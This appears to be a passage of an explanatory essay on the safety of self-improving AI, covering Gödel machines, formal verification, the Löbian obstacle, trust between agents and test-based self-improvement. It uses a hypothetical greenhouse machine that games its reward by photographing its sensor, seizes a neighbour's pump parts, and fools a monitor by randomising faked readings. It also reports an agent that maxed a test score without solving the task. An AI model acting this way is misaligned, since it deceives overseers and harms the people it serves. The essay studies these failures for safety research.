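Suppose the utility function counts healthy plants, and the axioms include the false statement that the sensor sends 11 exactly when the plants are healthy. Estimating the health of every plant takes a lot of computation, while reading two bits takes almost none. According to the axioms, counting readings of 11 ranks all possible futures the same way as counting healthy plants. The machine can therefore prove that switching to counting readings would save time for watering and so score higher under the old utility function. The designer could have repaired the machine before the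 switch by correcting that one axiom, but correcting it afterward would lead the machine to put up the photograph, because its utility function now counts readings instead of plants.

The machine may also delete its proof searcher and most of its other software in what Schmidhuber calls "uninteresting environments", where repeating one action earns the most. Growing food is complicated, but collecting good readings is simple once the photograph is up, so an environment that interests the grower can be uninteresting in this sense. The machine may then delete all its code for tending plants, and without a searcher it will not find a proof that it should restore that code.

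In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends 10 of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it, if it can prove that this will increase its expected total reward. Suppose the greenhouse machine spends 10 of its 100 days on similar work, which halves the good readings in that time from 8 to 4. The faster computer then raises the average for the other 90 days from 0.8 to 0.95 good readings a day. The total rises from 80 good readings to 89.5, which adds 28.5 to the reward.

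The machine will take any parts it needs from the neighbour's water pump unless the axioms assign a penalty of at least 28.5 to doing so. Schmidhuber's reward axioms can include penalties for physical actions, but the designer has to list them. If the designer leaves out something people value, the machine incurs no penalty for taking or damaging it.

### The reply that the design is goal-neutral

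Schmidhuber could fairly answer that none of this is a defect in the Gödel machine. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006) describes the machine's goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function" and states that a reward function can encode any formal problem. The machine is a method for pursuing a goal that its users choose. If they dislike what it does with sensor readings, they can give it a different utility function, including any value-learning proposal that someone manages to formalise. The machine's rule for changing utility functions would then help protect a good choice.

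This defence is as fair as it was for AIXI, but it also means the Global Optimality Theorem provides no evidence that a rewrite is good for people until somebody has supplied a suitable goal and true axioms. Supplying them is most of the work, and it remains to be done even if the goal is "formalisable".

Even an exactly defined goal can leave out something people care about. One of Schmidhuber's examples is to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The reward is $1/t$, where $t$ is the time the machine takes to produce and verify a proof. Mathematicians can state the conjecture exactly, but that statement doesn't specify whose property the machine may use to build a faster computer. Halving the time doubles the reward, so the machine has an incentive to build one if that saves more time than it takes.

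### Guarantees in restricted domains

A designer may not need to formalise everything people want. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes using a world model and a verifier to prove that a system meets a safety specification. The world model replaces the Gödel machine's environment and hardware axioms, and the specification replaces its utility function.

The proposal requires less of a specification than a Gödel machine requires of its utility function. The system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. For example, a greenhouse controller might have to keep the temperature between 10 and 35 degrees. Once it does so, dismantling a neighbour's pump would not make it any more compliant.

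The world model can also leave some of people's behaviour unspecified. The designer can include both the case where the grower leaves the door open and the case where the grower doesn't, without predicting which will happen, and require the verifier to show that the temperature stays within the limits in either case.

Engineers already write specifications like this for robots that must avoid collisions and for medical device software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests further uses, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It ranks specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (one that encodes everything people might want in every context). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3.

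The proposal's examples show why the higher levels are difficult. A system that translates computer code mainly has to produce a program that does the same as the old one. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but the proposal acknowledges that harm is vague and warns that measurable substitutes for it may fail once a system optimises for them.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee too. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with a probability of at least

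$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With daily steps and ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 days and 37% for 1,000 days. The bound holds only if errors are this rare under the policy the system actually follows. A system that searches widely for policies that look good in the model may find one that looks good because the model is wrong about it. Using the photograph is such a policy if the model treats the sensor as reliable.

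### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they had them, a prover would need more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could easily collect. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose formal guarantee covered its software but not the physical landing.

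Nora Ammann, who co-authored the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might state only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it without specifying the temperature of every pot. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more.

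Ammann also recommends a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup system when they disagree. In the greenhouse, the monitor would catch a machine that put up the photograph every day. If the model predicts a good reading with probability 0.9 each day, independently of other days, the chance of 100 good readings in a row is about 1 in 38,000. But a machine that put up the photograph on about 90 of the 100 days, chosen at random, would match the prediction. To catch that machine, the monitor would need a second source of information about the plants.

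A sound model of temperature is much easier to build than a sound model of people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting that psychology. A model that allowed every possible human reaction would be sound, but some of those reactions are harmful, so the verifier might be unable to approve any conversation. Ruling any of them out would require psychological knowledge that the commenter doubts anyone can formalise.

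*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues more generally that good models are possible. A dangerous AI would need a sufficiently accurate world model to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI can exist, such a model can too. This is plausible, but people might be unable to check the AI's model. The paper acknowledges a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model has to cover human behaviour.

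The paper also replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that its own approach at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but only if someone who knows about greenhouses reads the axioms. A grower can check a list of axioms for a false statement about a sensor, but would struggle to find one inside a neural network.

In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed the approach as a research area and described verifiable models of an AI's effects on its environment as "challenging to construct". Automated theorem proving has improved faster, which mainly helps with the verifier. Amin's 2026 self-modifying interpreter needs no model of the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, but argues that this is no substitute for working on AI safety.

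### Whose preferences does the utility function represent?

A designer might hope to derive the utility function from people's preferences. The standard result is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries and never ranks them in a circle, and that their preferences also meet two conditions on mixtures of lotteries, called continuity and independence. Then some utility function $u$ represents those preferences:

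$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

The left-hand side means that the person likes lottery $p$ at least as much as lottery $q$. We construct $u$ by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For example, the grower might like tomatoes best and an empty greenhouse least. If the grower is also indifferent between getting cress for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of tomatoes and a 30% chance of an empty greenhouse, cress has a utility of 0.7.

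*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises this theorem in Lean and applies it to alignment by defining an AI with aligned preferences. Anyone constructing such an AI must supply the items listed in the definition, including the human preferences, the AI's utility function and a proof that this function represents the AI's own preferences. Nothing on the list requires the function to represent the human preferences. The only link between the two sets of preferences is a "deference principle", which is also on the list, so it is assumed rather than proved.

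The printed code reverses the deference principle. Li explains the principle as requiring the AI to rank $p$ at least as high as $q$ if people prefer $p$ to everything they prefer $q$ to, but the code swaps $p$ and $q$ in the condition. If the grower prefers tomatoes to an empty greenhouse, the code therefore requires the AI to rank the empty greenhouse at least as high as the tomatoes.

The definition also includes a safety constraint. For any lottery that might lead to a catastrophe, there must be some lottery that the AI ranks at least as high. But every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so every lottery satisfies the constraint, including one that is certain to burn down the greenhouse.

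Another mistake, in Li's continuity condition, affects the theorem itself. The usual condition applies when a person strictly prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third. It requires some mixture of the first and third to be better than the second. Li's version also applies when the first and second lotteries are the same. It then requires some gamble between tomatoes and an empty greenhouse to be better than guaranteed tomatoes, which contradicts one of Li's own results. The printed axioms can hold only for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes.

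An AI that gives every outcome a utility of 0 meets every condition in the printed definition, including the deference principle in either direction. It would count as aligned even though it assigns the same utility whether or not the greenhouse burns down.

These mistakes are easy to correct, and they don't cast doubt on the 1944 theorem. But Lean can't detect them, because it checks whether conclusions follow from definitions, not whether the definitions match their author's intentions. Somebody would still have to supply the human preferences in a corrected version. Li notes in the code that these preferences may not satisfy the theorem's conditions, in which case no utility function of this kind represents them.

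## Whether a proof searcher can trust its successor

Suppose someone gives the greenhouse machine a good utility function and true axioms about plants. A rewrite that waters the pots in a fixed order may be easy to justify, because the machine can work out what the new program will do. A successor that also searches for proofs and acts on them is harder to justify. The machine cannot predict what this successor will do without carrying out the same search, so it has to trust proofs it has not seen.

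MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection". The aim is for an agent to reason reliably about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

### An agent that checks suggestions

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study the problem in an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a fallback policy, which is a default that its designers trust, such as doing nothing. It also has a suggester, a cleverer program that they do not fully trust. After an observation $o$, the suggester can propose an action $a$, along with a proof that

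$$EU(o,a)\;\ge\;EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

Here $EU$ is expected utility and $\pi_{fb}(o)$ is the fallback action. A verifier checks the proof in an axiom system $T$. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the fallback action.

Anyone who believes that $T$ is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it takes either the fallback action or one that $T$ proves to be no worse. The argument holds even if the suggester is careless or malicious.

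One possible action is to replace the agent with a new suggester-verifier agent, which has its own suggester, fallback policy and axiom system $T'$. To approve the replacement, the old agent can try to prove three statements:

1. The value of the replacement is the average value of what the new agent will do after each possible observation, allowing for some chance that the hardware fails.
2. If the new agent always used its fallback policy, it would do at least as well as the old fallback action.
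3. The new agent never does worse than its own fallback policy.

Facts about the environment may be enough to prove 1 and 2. To prove 3, the old agent would naturally repeat the argument that convinced its designers. But the designers relied on their belief that $T$'s theorems are true, so the old agent needs the same belief about its successor's theorems:

$$T\vdash\;\forall n:\;\Box_{T'}\varphi(n)\rightarrow\varphi(n)$$

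The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and $\Box_{T'}$ means "$T'$ proves that". The line has to hold for every formula φ. In words, $T$ proves that whatever the successor proves is true.

### Where the argument breaks

The obvious choice is to let the successor use the same axiom system, so that $T'$ is $T$. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any axiom system with enough arithmetic:

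$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". The statement "if $T$ proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "$T$ is consistent". If $T$ proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves that 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

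A designer could still add the missing belief to $T$ as an axiom. The axiom would imply that any action $T$ proves to be at least as good as the fallback is in fact at least as good. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, and the verifier would approve smashing the greenhouse windows. Without the axiom, the machine cannot use this belief to approve even a copy of itself with one small bug fixed.

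Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. Their draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduced "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into the obstacle.

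### The button that nobody presses

An agent can also trust itself too much, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example that needs no formal logic. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button but does not care when. Each day, it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation the next day. It reasons like this:

1. If it does nothing today, then tomorrow it will either press the button or find a good argument that a later version will press it.
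2. In both cases, the button goes down eventually.
3. It can therefore do nothing today.

The agent reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

In the formal version, the fallback action is to press the button, which has a utility of 1. Doing nothing has the utility of whatever the same agent will achieve tomorrow. An agent that can assume its own theorems are true can prove that doing nothing is no worse than pressing, so its verifier approves doing nothing. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't make this assumption, so it finds no proof and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the ZFC agent from the paradox, and anyone who removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

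The example depends on an endless future. If the grower needs the button pressed within ten days, an agent that reaches the tenth day cannot put it off again. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the paradox hard to take seriously because so many reasoning systems fail on infinite problems, which seem unlikely to arise. This is a fair doubt about how often a real machine would procrastinate forever, but the agent has also proved that some later version will press the button, which is false, and an axiom system that proves false statements is a poor basis for a gate.

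### Weaker successors and narrower trust

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker axiom system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ contain $T_n$ plus axioms stating that $T_n$'s theorems are true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and cannot justify another rewrite this way.

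Starting with a higher number only postpones the end, and it requires the designers to believe more axioms. Each successor also loses some of its predecessor's proving power, which is odd for a self-improving agent.

A more promising approach uses Fallenstein's sequence of sound systems $T_n$, each of which trusts the next. The index $n$ increases with each rewrite instead of decreasing, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. However, $T_n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$ only about statements of the form "for every $\ell$, ψ", where a computer can check ψ for any given $\ell$. One such statement is "for every time $\ell$, the AI has not destroyed the world by $\ell$". "Some later version will press the button" does not have this form, since no finite amount of waiting could refute it.

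Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected utility can have the right form if later steps count for less. Suppose the greenhouse machine can earn at most 1 a day, and the weights of all future days add up to 10. A new version would earn 0.9 a day, and the fallback policy earns 0.8. For any number of days, a computer can add the new version's reward so far to the most it could earn afterwards. This upper limit starts at 10 and falls towards 9, while the fallback policy's total so far starts at 0 and rises towards 8. The new version is at least as good if the upper limit is at least the fallback's total, whichever days the computer compares.

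This works only if a computer can calculate the utilities and weights exactly, as rational numbers, so it doesn't cover every utility function that a designer could define in the language of set theory.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that some proof-based agents can tile when they can prove certain basic properties of their environment, and shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment.

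In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard proposes removing infinite sets from the definitions. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most about $10^{120}$ bits of information. Hibbard argues that agents in such a universe can use a logical theory that is both consistent and complete, which Gödel showed is impossible for systems with ordinary arithmetic. In a finite world, checking every case can in principle settle any question. But a machine inside that world has nowhere near enough time to check every case, so it would still need a reason to trust conclusions it had not checked.

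### Can a Gödel machine approve a rewrite?

Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to turn into another Gödel machine (carrying on unchanged counts as turning into an identical one). The machine cannot prove that its own axiom system is consistent, so it meets the Löbian obstacle when it considers a successor that uses the same system. It could avoid this by accepting only successors with weaker systems, but Fallenstein and Soares consider that undesirable.

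A stranger problem is that the target theorem requires a rewrite to be worth more than continuing unchanged, and an unchanged machine with inconsistent axioms might happen to do very well. Its searcher could use the contradiction to "prove" that any program it found was an improvement, and it might find the best program there is.

In the greenhouse, suppose a rewrite would end the proof search and raise the average reward from 0.8 to 0.85 a day for the remaining 100 days. The rewrite is worth 85 in total, compared with 80 for the present routine. But if the axiom system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might adopt a perfect program tomorrow, earning 0.8 today and 1 on each of the other 99 days, for a total of 99.8. The machine cannot prove that its axiom system is consistent, so it cannot rule this out and has no proof that the rewrite is better than staying unchanged.

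This may seem to contradict Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers the whole chain of rewrites, which is his answer to the worry that later rewrites might be destructive.

The two positions are logically compatible. Schmidhuber describes what follows once the machine has a proof, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that it will have trouble finding one. The Global Optimality Theorem also assumes that the axiom system is consistent. People can make that assumption when they reason about the machine, but the machine cannot prove it, so it cannot use the theorem to approve its own rewrites.

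They do conflict over how easy such proofs will be. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But if the axiom system were inconsistent, a faster searcher might simply reach a harmful rewrite sooner. The machine has to rule this out to prove that the extra speed is useful. Because its lifetime is limited, it needs to rule out only contradictions short enough to find in that time. But checking every possible proof of that length would leave it no time for anything else.

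However, the objection does not block every rewrite. In Schmidhuber's example of a world where pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, the unchanged machine can at best start pressing later. This holds whether or not its axiom system is consistent, so the machine can prove that it should switch now.

The photograph has the same advantage. If the axioms imply that it will produce a 1 every day, the unchanged machine could not earn more. The machine can therefore prove that putting up the photograph is at least as good as carrying on, which is enough under Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem. In this example, the obstacle blocks a modest improvement in tending the plants but does not stop the machine from cheating.

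### Trust without proof

Fallenstein and Soares accept that agents that reason about the world by formal logic are unrealistic, but they think logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code and that similar problems will appear in other frameworks. People rely on their own future judgement without proving anything, but a self-improving system might make many more changes to itself than a person does. If each of 10,000 rewrites had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being disastrous, the chance of avoiding disaster would be about 1 in 22,000.

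In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz developed a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do, although probabilities had seemed to offer a solution.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before they can prove or refute them, and revise those probabilities as they compute. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

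A logical inductor trusts its own later beliefs in a particular sense. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) begins with a weaker property, that the inductor does not expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction. This is not yet trust. A reasoner could think a statement 50% likely, expect to settle on either 90% or 10%, and also expect to be wrong whichever it settled on. The self-trust theorem excludes this. Roughly, if $P_n$ is the inductor's probability on day $n$ and $f(n)$ is a later day, then

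$$P_n\big(\varphi \,\big|\, P_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p$$

If the inductor learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of a statement, it would now give that statement a probability of at least about 95%.

Trust in later beliefs needs an exception for statements like "my later probability for this statement will be at most 95%". If the later probability is above 95%, the statement is false, so trusting that probability would be a mistake. In the theorem, the inductor therefore sees only a slightly blurred version of its later probabilities. This trust is weaker than what the suggester-verifier agent needed, but it does not produce a contradiction.

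The guarantee holds only in the long run. *Logical Induction* points out that someone could ruin the inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day, for example by setting every probability to 0, and it would still count as a logical inductor. The guarantee therefore would not protect a grower whose machine approved an irreversible rewrite on that day. The theorem is also about the inductor's own beliefs after more thinking, and a successor with a different program might not share them.

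*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lowers the standard in another way. It accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. That may be achievable, but it makes the length of the period a safety assumption. If the period is 30 days, the greenhouse machine could approve the program that tends the plants for 42 days and then neglects them.

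### Trust as not wanting to interfere

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust by an agent's preferences instead of a search for a proof. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, so trust depends on which modifications are available. A set of an agent's properties tiles if the agent's earlier stages trust its later ones and so have no motive to change those properties.

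Demski and colleagues apply this definition to updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. One of their examples shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

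Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But an ordinary agent that sees heads has nothing to gain by paying, so it will refuse. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would want to become an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

Their simplest theorem covers an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could behave the same way without doing so. Everitt and colleagues' assumption of modification independence plays a similar role. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a decision it cannot predict. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had argued that a good tiling result should allow for such decisions.

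An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to choose twice between a green button and a red one. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its other choice is green, it will press red. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both choices together.

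The strongest theorem in *Understanding Trust* covers an agent of this type that knows its own decision rule but not which actions the rule will produce. The theorem assumes that these coordination problems do not arise, that a rewrite changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that a rewrite cannot lead to further rewrites. The last two assumptions exclude most of the self-modification a Gödel machine is designed to do.

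Another assumption is roughly that the agent never underestimates the value of its own later choices. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that the assumption comes close to requiring the agent to predict its own actions after all. They propose to build a more realistic version on logical induction. One unsolved problem is that an updateless agent keeps acting on its early beliefs, which in a logical inductor can be almost anything. They conjecture that extra conditions on the inductor's beliefs will make a theorem possible for this version.

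In a follow-up paper, Demski no longer assumes that rewrites are certain to work, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski has also lost interest in the proof-based approach and expects probabilistic results to be strong enough. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of a research stream for new alignment researchers, gives the long-term aim as clarifying when people can justifiably trust AI. An agent trusting itself is a simpler starting point, but still a difficult one.

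The same definition covers trust between people and machines. A machine that trusted the grower in this sense would not want to interfere when the grower opened the control panel, and a grower who trusted the machine would not want to open it. Demski and colleagues suggest that people's trust in AI may be an even more important problem than an AI's trust in its successors, because it raises the question of which properties are worth preserving.

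### What a successor inherits

Fallenstein and Soares's agent judges every successor by the function $EU$, which contains both the agent's goal and its model of the world. If $EU$ counts sensor readings, a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would let the machine approve thousands of successors, each better than the last at keeping the photograph in place. The grower would then be better off if the machine could not approve any successors and stayed mediocre.

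*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which classes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", describes a result in which a system never modifies its goal, but the true score still falls because it differs from the proxy that the system improves. In the greenhouse, the proxy is the number of 1s and the true score is the harvest. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents would pass on a goal of collecting 1s as faithfully as a goal of growing food, and Demski and colleagues' theorems hold for either goal.

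## Self-improvement judged by tests instead of proofs

A machine that cannot prove a successor is better can still test it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that rewrites its own code, as a Gödel machine does, but judges each new version by its score on a set of test problems. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, giving a language model a tool for running tests might help or confuse it, depending on its training.

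### An archive of coding agents

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. Every new version that can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores lower than the version it came from.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the test problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 problems and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents attempt 200 in total.

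Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in Python software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One new feature let the agent replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and another had it make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both. Self-modification also mattered, since progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes.

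The gains carried over between benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the original agent's 20.0%.

A test score measures only what an agent can do now, whereas the Gödel machine's target theorem also accounts for what its later rewrites would achieve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but the system has to estimate it from the descendants it has tested.

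Zhang and colleagues openly state their key assumption that agents that score higher on coding problems are also better at improving themselves. This is plausible because agents improve themselves by rewriting their own code. But the assumption is only about skill, and a user would also need to assume that a higher-scoring agent is closer to what they want. In a separate experiment, one agent reached a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could worsen the effects of that omission.

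The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that an agent can also edit its procedure for proposing improvements, which was partly written by hand in the original.

### A limited allowance for mistakes

Test scores are noisy. If an agent can solve half of all problems, its score on a sample of 60 will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. The rise from 20% to 50% is far too large to be luck, but the gain from a single step could be. If a gate has a 5% chance of accepting a change that makes no difference, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 40 such changes.

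Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine limits this risk over the whole run. The machine can look for promising changes however it likes. It then freezes one candidate and compares it with the current version on fresh data. It adopts the candidate only if the comparison produces an "improvement certificate", which is the result of a statistical test that a candidate no better than the current version would rarely pass. In the $k$-th test, such a candidate may pass with a probability of at most $\alpha_k$. The designer chooses a total allowance δ and divides it among the tests, for example by

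$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k = \delta$$

With δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. A failed test uses up its share too, and restarting the machine must not reset the count. The probability that the machine ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%, however many candidates it tests, and the proof consists mostly of adding up the probabilities.

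Suppose the greenhouse machine tests a new watering program on 100 pairs of matching benches, each with its own sensor. The current program controls one bench in each pair, and the new program controls the other. In 80 pairs, both sensors send the same reading. In 15 of the other 20, only the new program's sensor sends a 1, and in the remaining 5, only the current program's sensor does. If the new program were no better, the probability of it doing this well would be at most 2.1%. That is low enough to pass if the program is the first candidate, but not if it is the second.

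A program that puts a photograph in front of every sensor does much better. If the current program gets a 1 on 80 benches, all 20 disagreements favour the photograph. That would happen by chance less than once in a million times, so the program would pass even as the 200th candidate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot repair a badly chosen objective. They also assume that no candidate can alter the test, its data or the record of how much of the allowance is left.

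The certificate is also weaker than the target theorem, because it compares a candidate only with the current version, not with continuing the search. A certified change could therefore lead the machine away from a much better one.

### What the certificates cost

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem in which a program chooses how finely to divide an interval when it estimates integrals. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each rule:

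| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a mistaken adoption | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening test only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation test, 5% allowance each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Adding a confirmation test produced almost all of the benefit. Dividing the allowance over the run used more resources without improving the result. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, none of the three rules made a mistake and all reached the same success rate, so the screening test was the most efficient.

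In another set of simulations, the Statistical Gödel Machine made a mistake in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for separate tests with a 5% allowance. But nearly all the mistakes it avoided involved changes that made no difference, and it missed more real improvements. In one setting with only small improvements available, it adopted an average of 0.32 per run, compared with 1.30 for the separate tests.

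In a short demonstration with a real learning system, the first candidate to replace an image classifier was a version trained further at a lower learning rate. It was right on 11.9 percentage points more of the test images, so the system adopted it. A second candidate, trained from the first, had seemed slightly better during development. In 25,000 fresh comparisons, only the candidate was right in 401 and only the current version was right in 405, so the system rejected the candidate. Two tests cannot show how often the method errs over a long run. Wu and colleagues now describe their earlier results on learning systems as exploratory, because the recorded evidence does not establish that the changes qualified for certificates.

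The shrinking allowance can also stop improvement. If each test uses at most a fixed number of independent yes-or-no observations, the machine will almost certainly adopt only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and better versions always exist.

### When a machine outgrows its data

A machine that changes how it learns can also be misled by how well it fits past data. Suppose the greenhouse machine predicts from the temperature whether a plant will thrive. It fits a polynomial to past observations and predicts "yes" wherever the polynomial is positive. A straight line can change sign only once, so it fits well only if the data follow a simple pattern. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any ten observations at different temperatures, even if the results were pure chance. Raising the degree never makes the best fit worse, so a machine that judges itself by this fit may keep raising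 the degree.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give an exact condition for when such a machine can still learn reliably. They measure the flexibility of a set of prediction rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable, this is $d+1$. Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain every rule that the machine could reach through its changes. Then some fixed amount of data is enough for any required accuracy and confidence, whatever process generates the data, if and only if

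$$VC(\mathcal{G}) \le K < \infty$$

The limit has to apply to all reachable rules together. A set of one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a machine that can move through infinitely many such sets might be able to reach every possible rule.

Requiring a proof does not solve this problem. The agents in Wang and colleagues' model change themselves only after proving that the change immediately raises their utility. If that utility is how well the agent fits ten observations, the proof can be correct even though the changed agent predicts new observations no better than chance.

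Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates. The first requires the candidate's error rate on separate data to be at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$ lower than the current version's, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the improvement the designer wants. The second requires the candidate's rules to belong to a family of limited VC dimension that the designer fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the machine starts with an error rate of 20%, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 5%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the machine can make at most 15 changes.

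A machine that violates the condition may still learn well, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than this kind of theory predicts. The theorem establishes only that no guarantee covers every possible source of data. It also assumes that the data come from a fixed source, which is false if the machine can change what the sensor sends. The gates work only if the machine cannot weaken them. Wang and colleagues point out that a gate protecting the gates would need protection too, and they do not claim to have solved this problem.

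### A program that defeats any automatic judge

*The Self-Improvement Problem* asks whether any automatic gate could recognise exactly the true improvements. It represents the current agent and a proposed replacement as programs $p$ and $q$, and gives each a true score $J$. A certifier $V$ is a program that always finishes and outputs 1 to approve the replacement or 0 to reject it. It is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves all of them:

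$$\text{sound: } V(p,q)=1 \Rightarrow J(q)>J(p)$$

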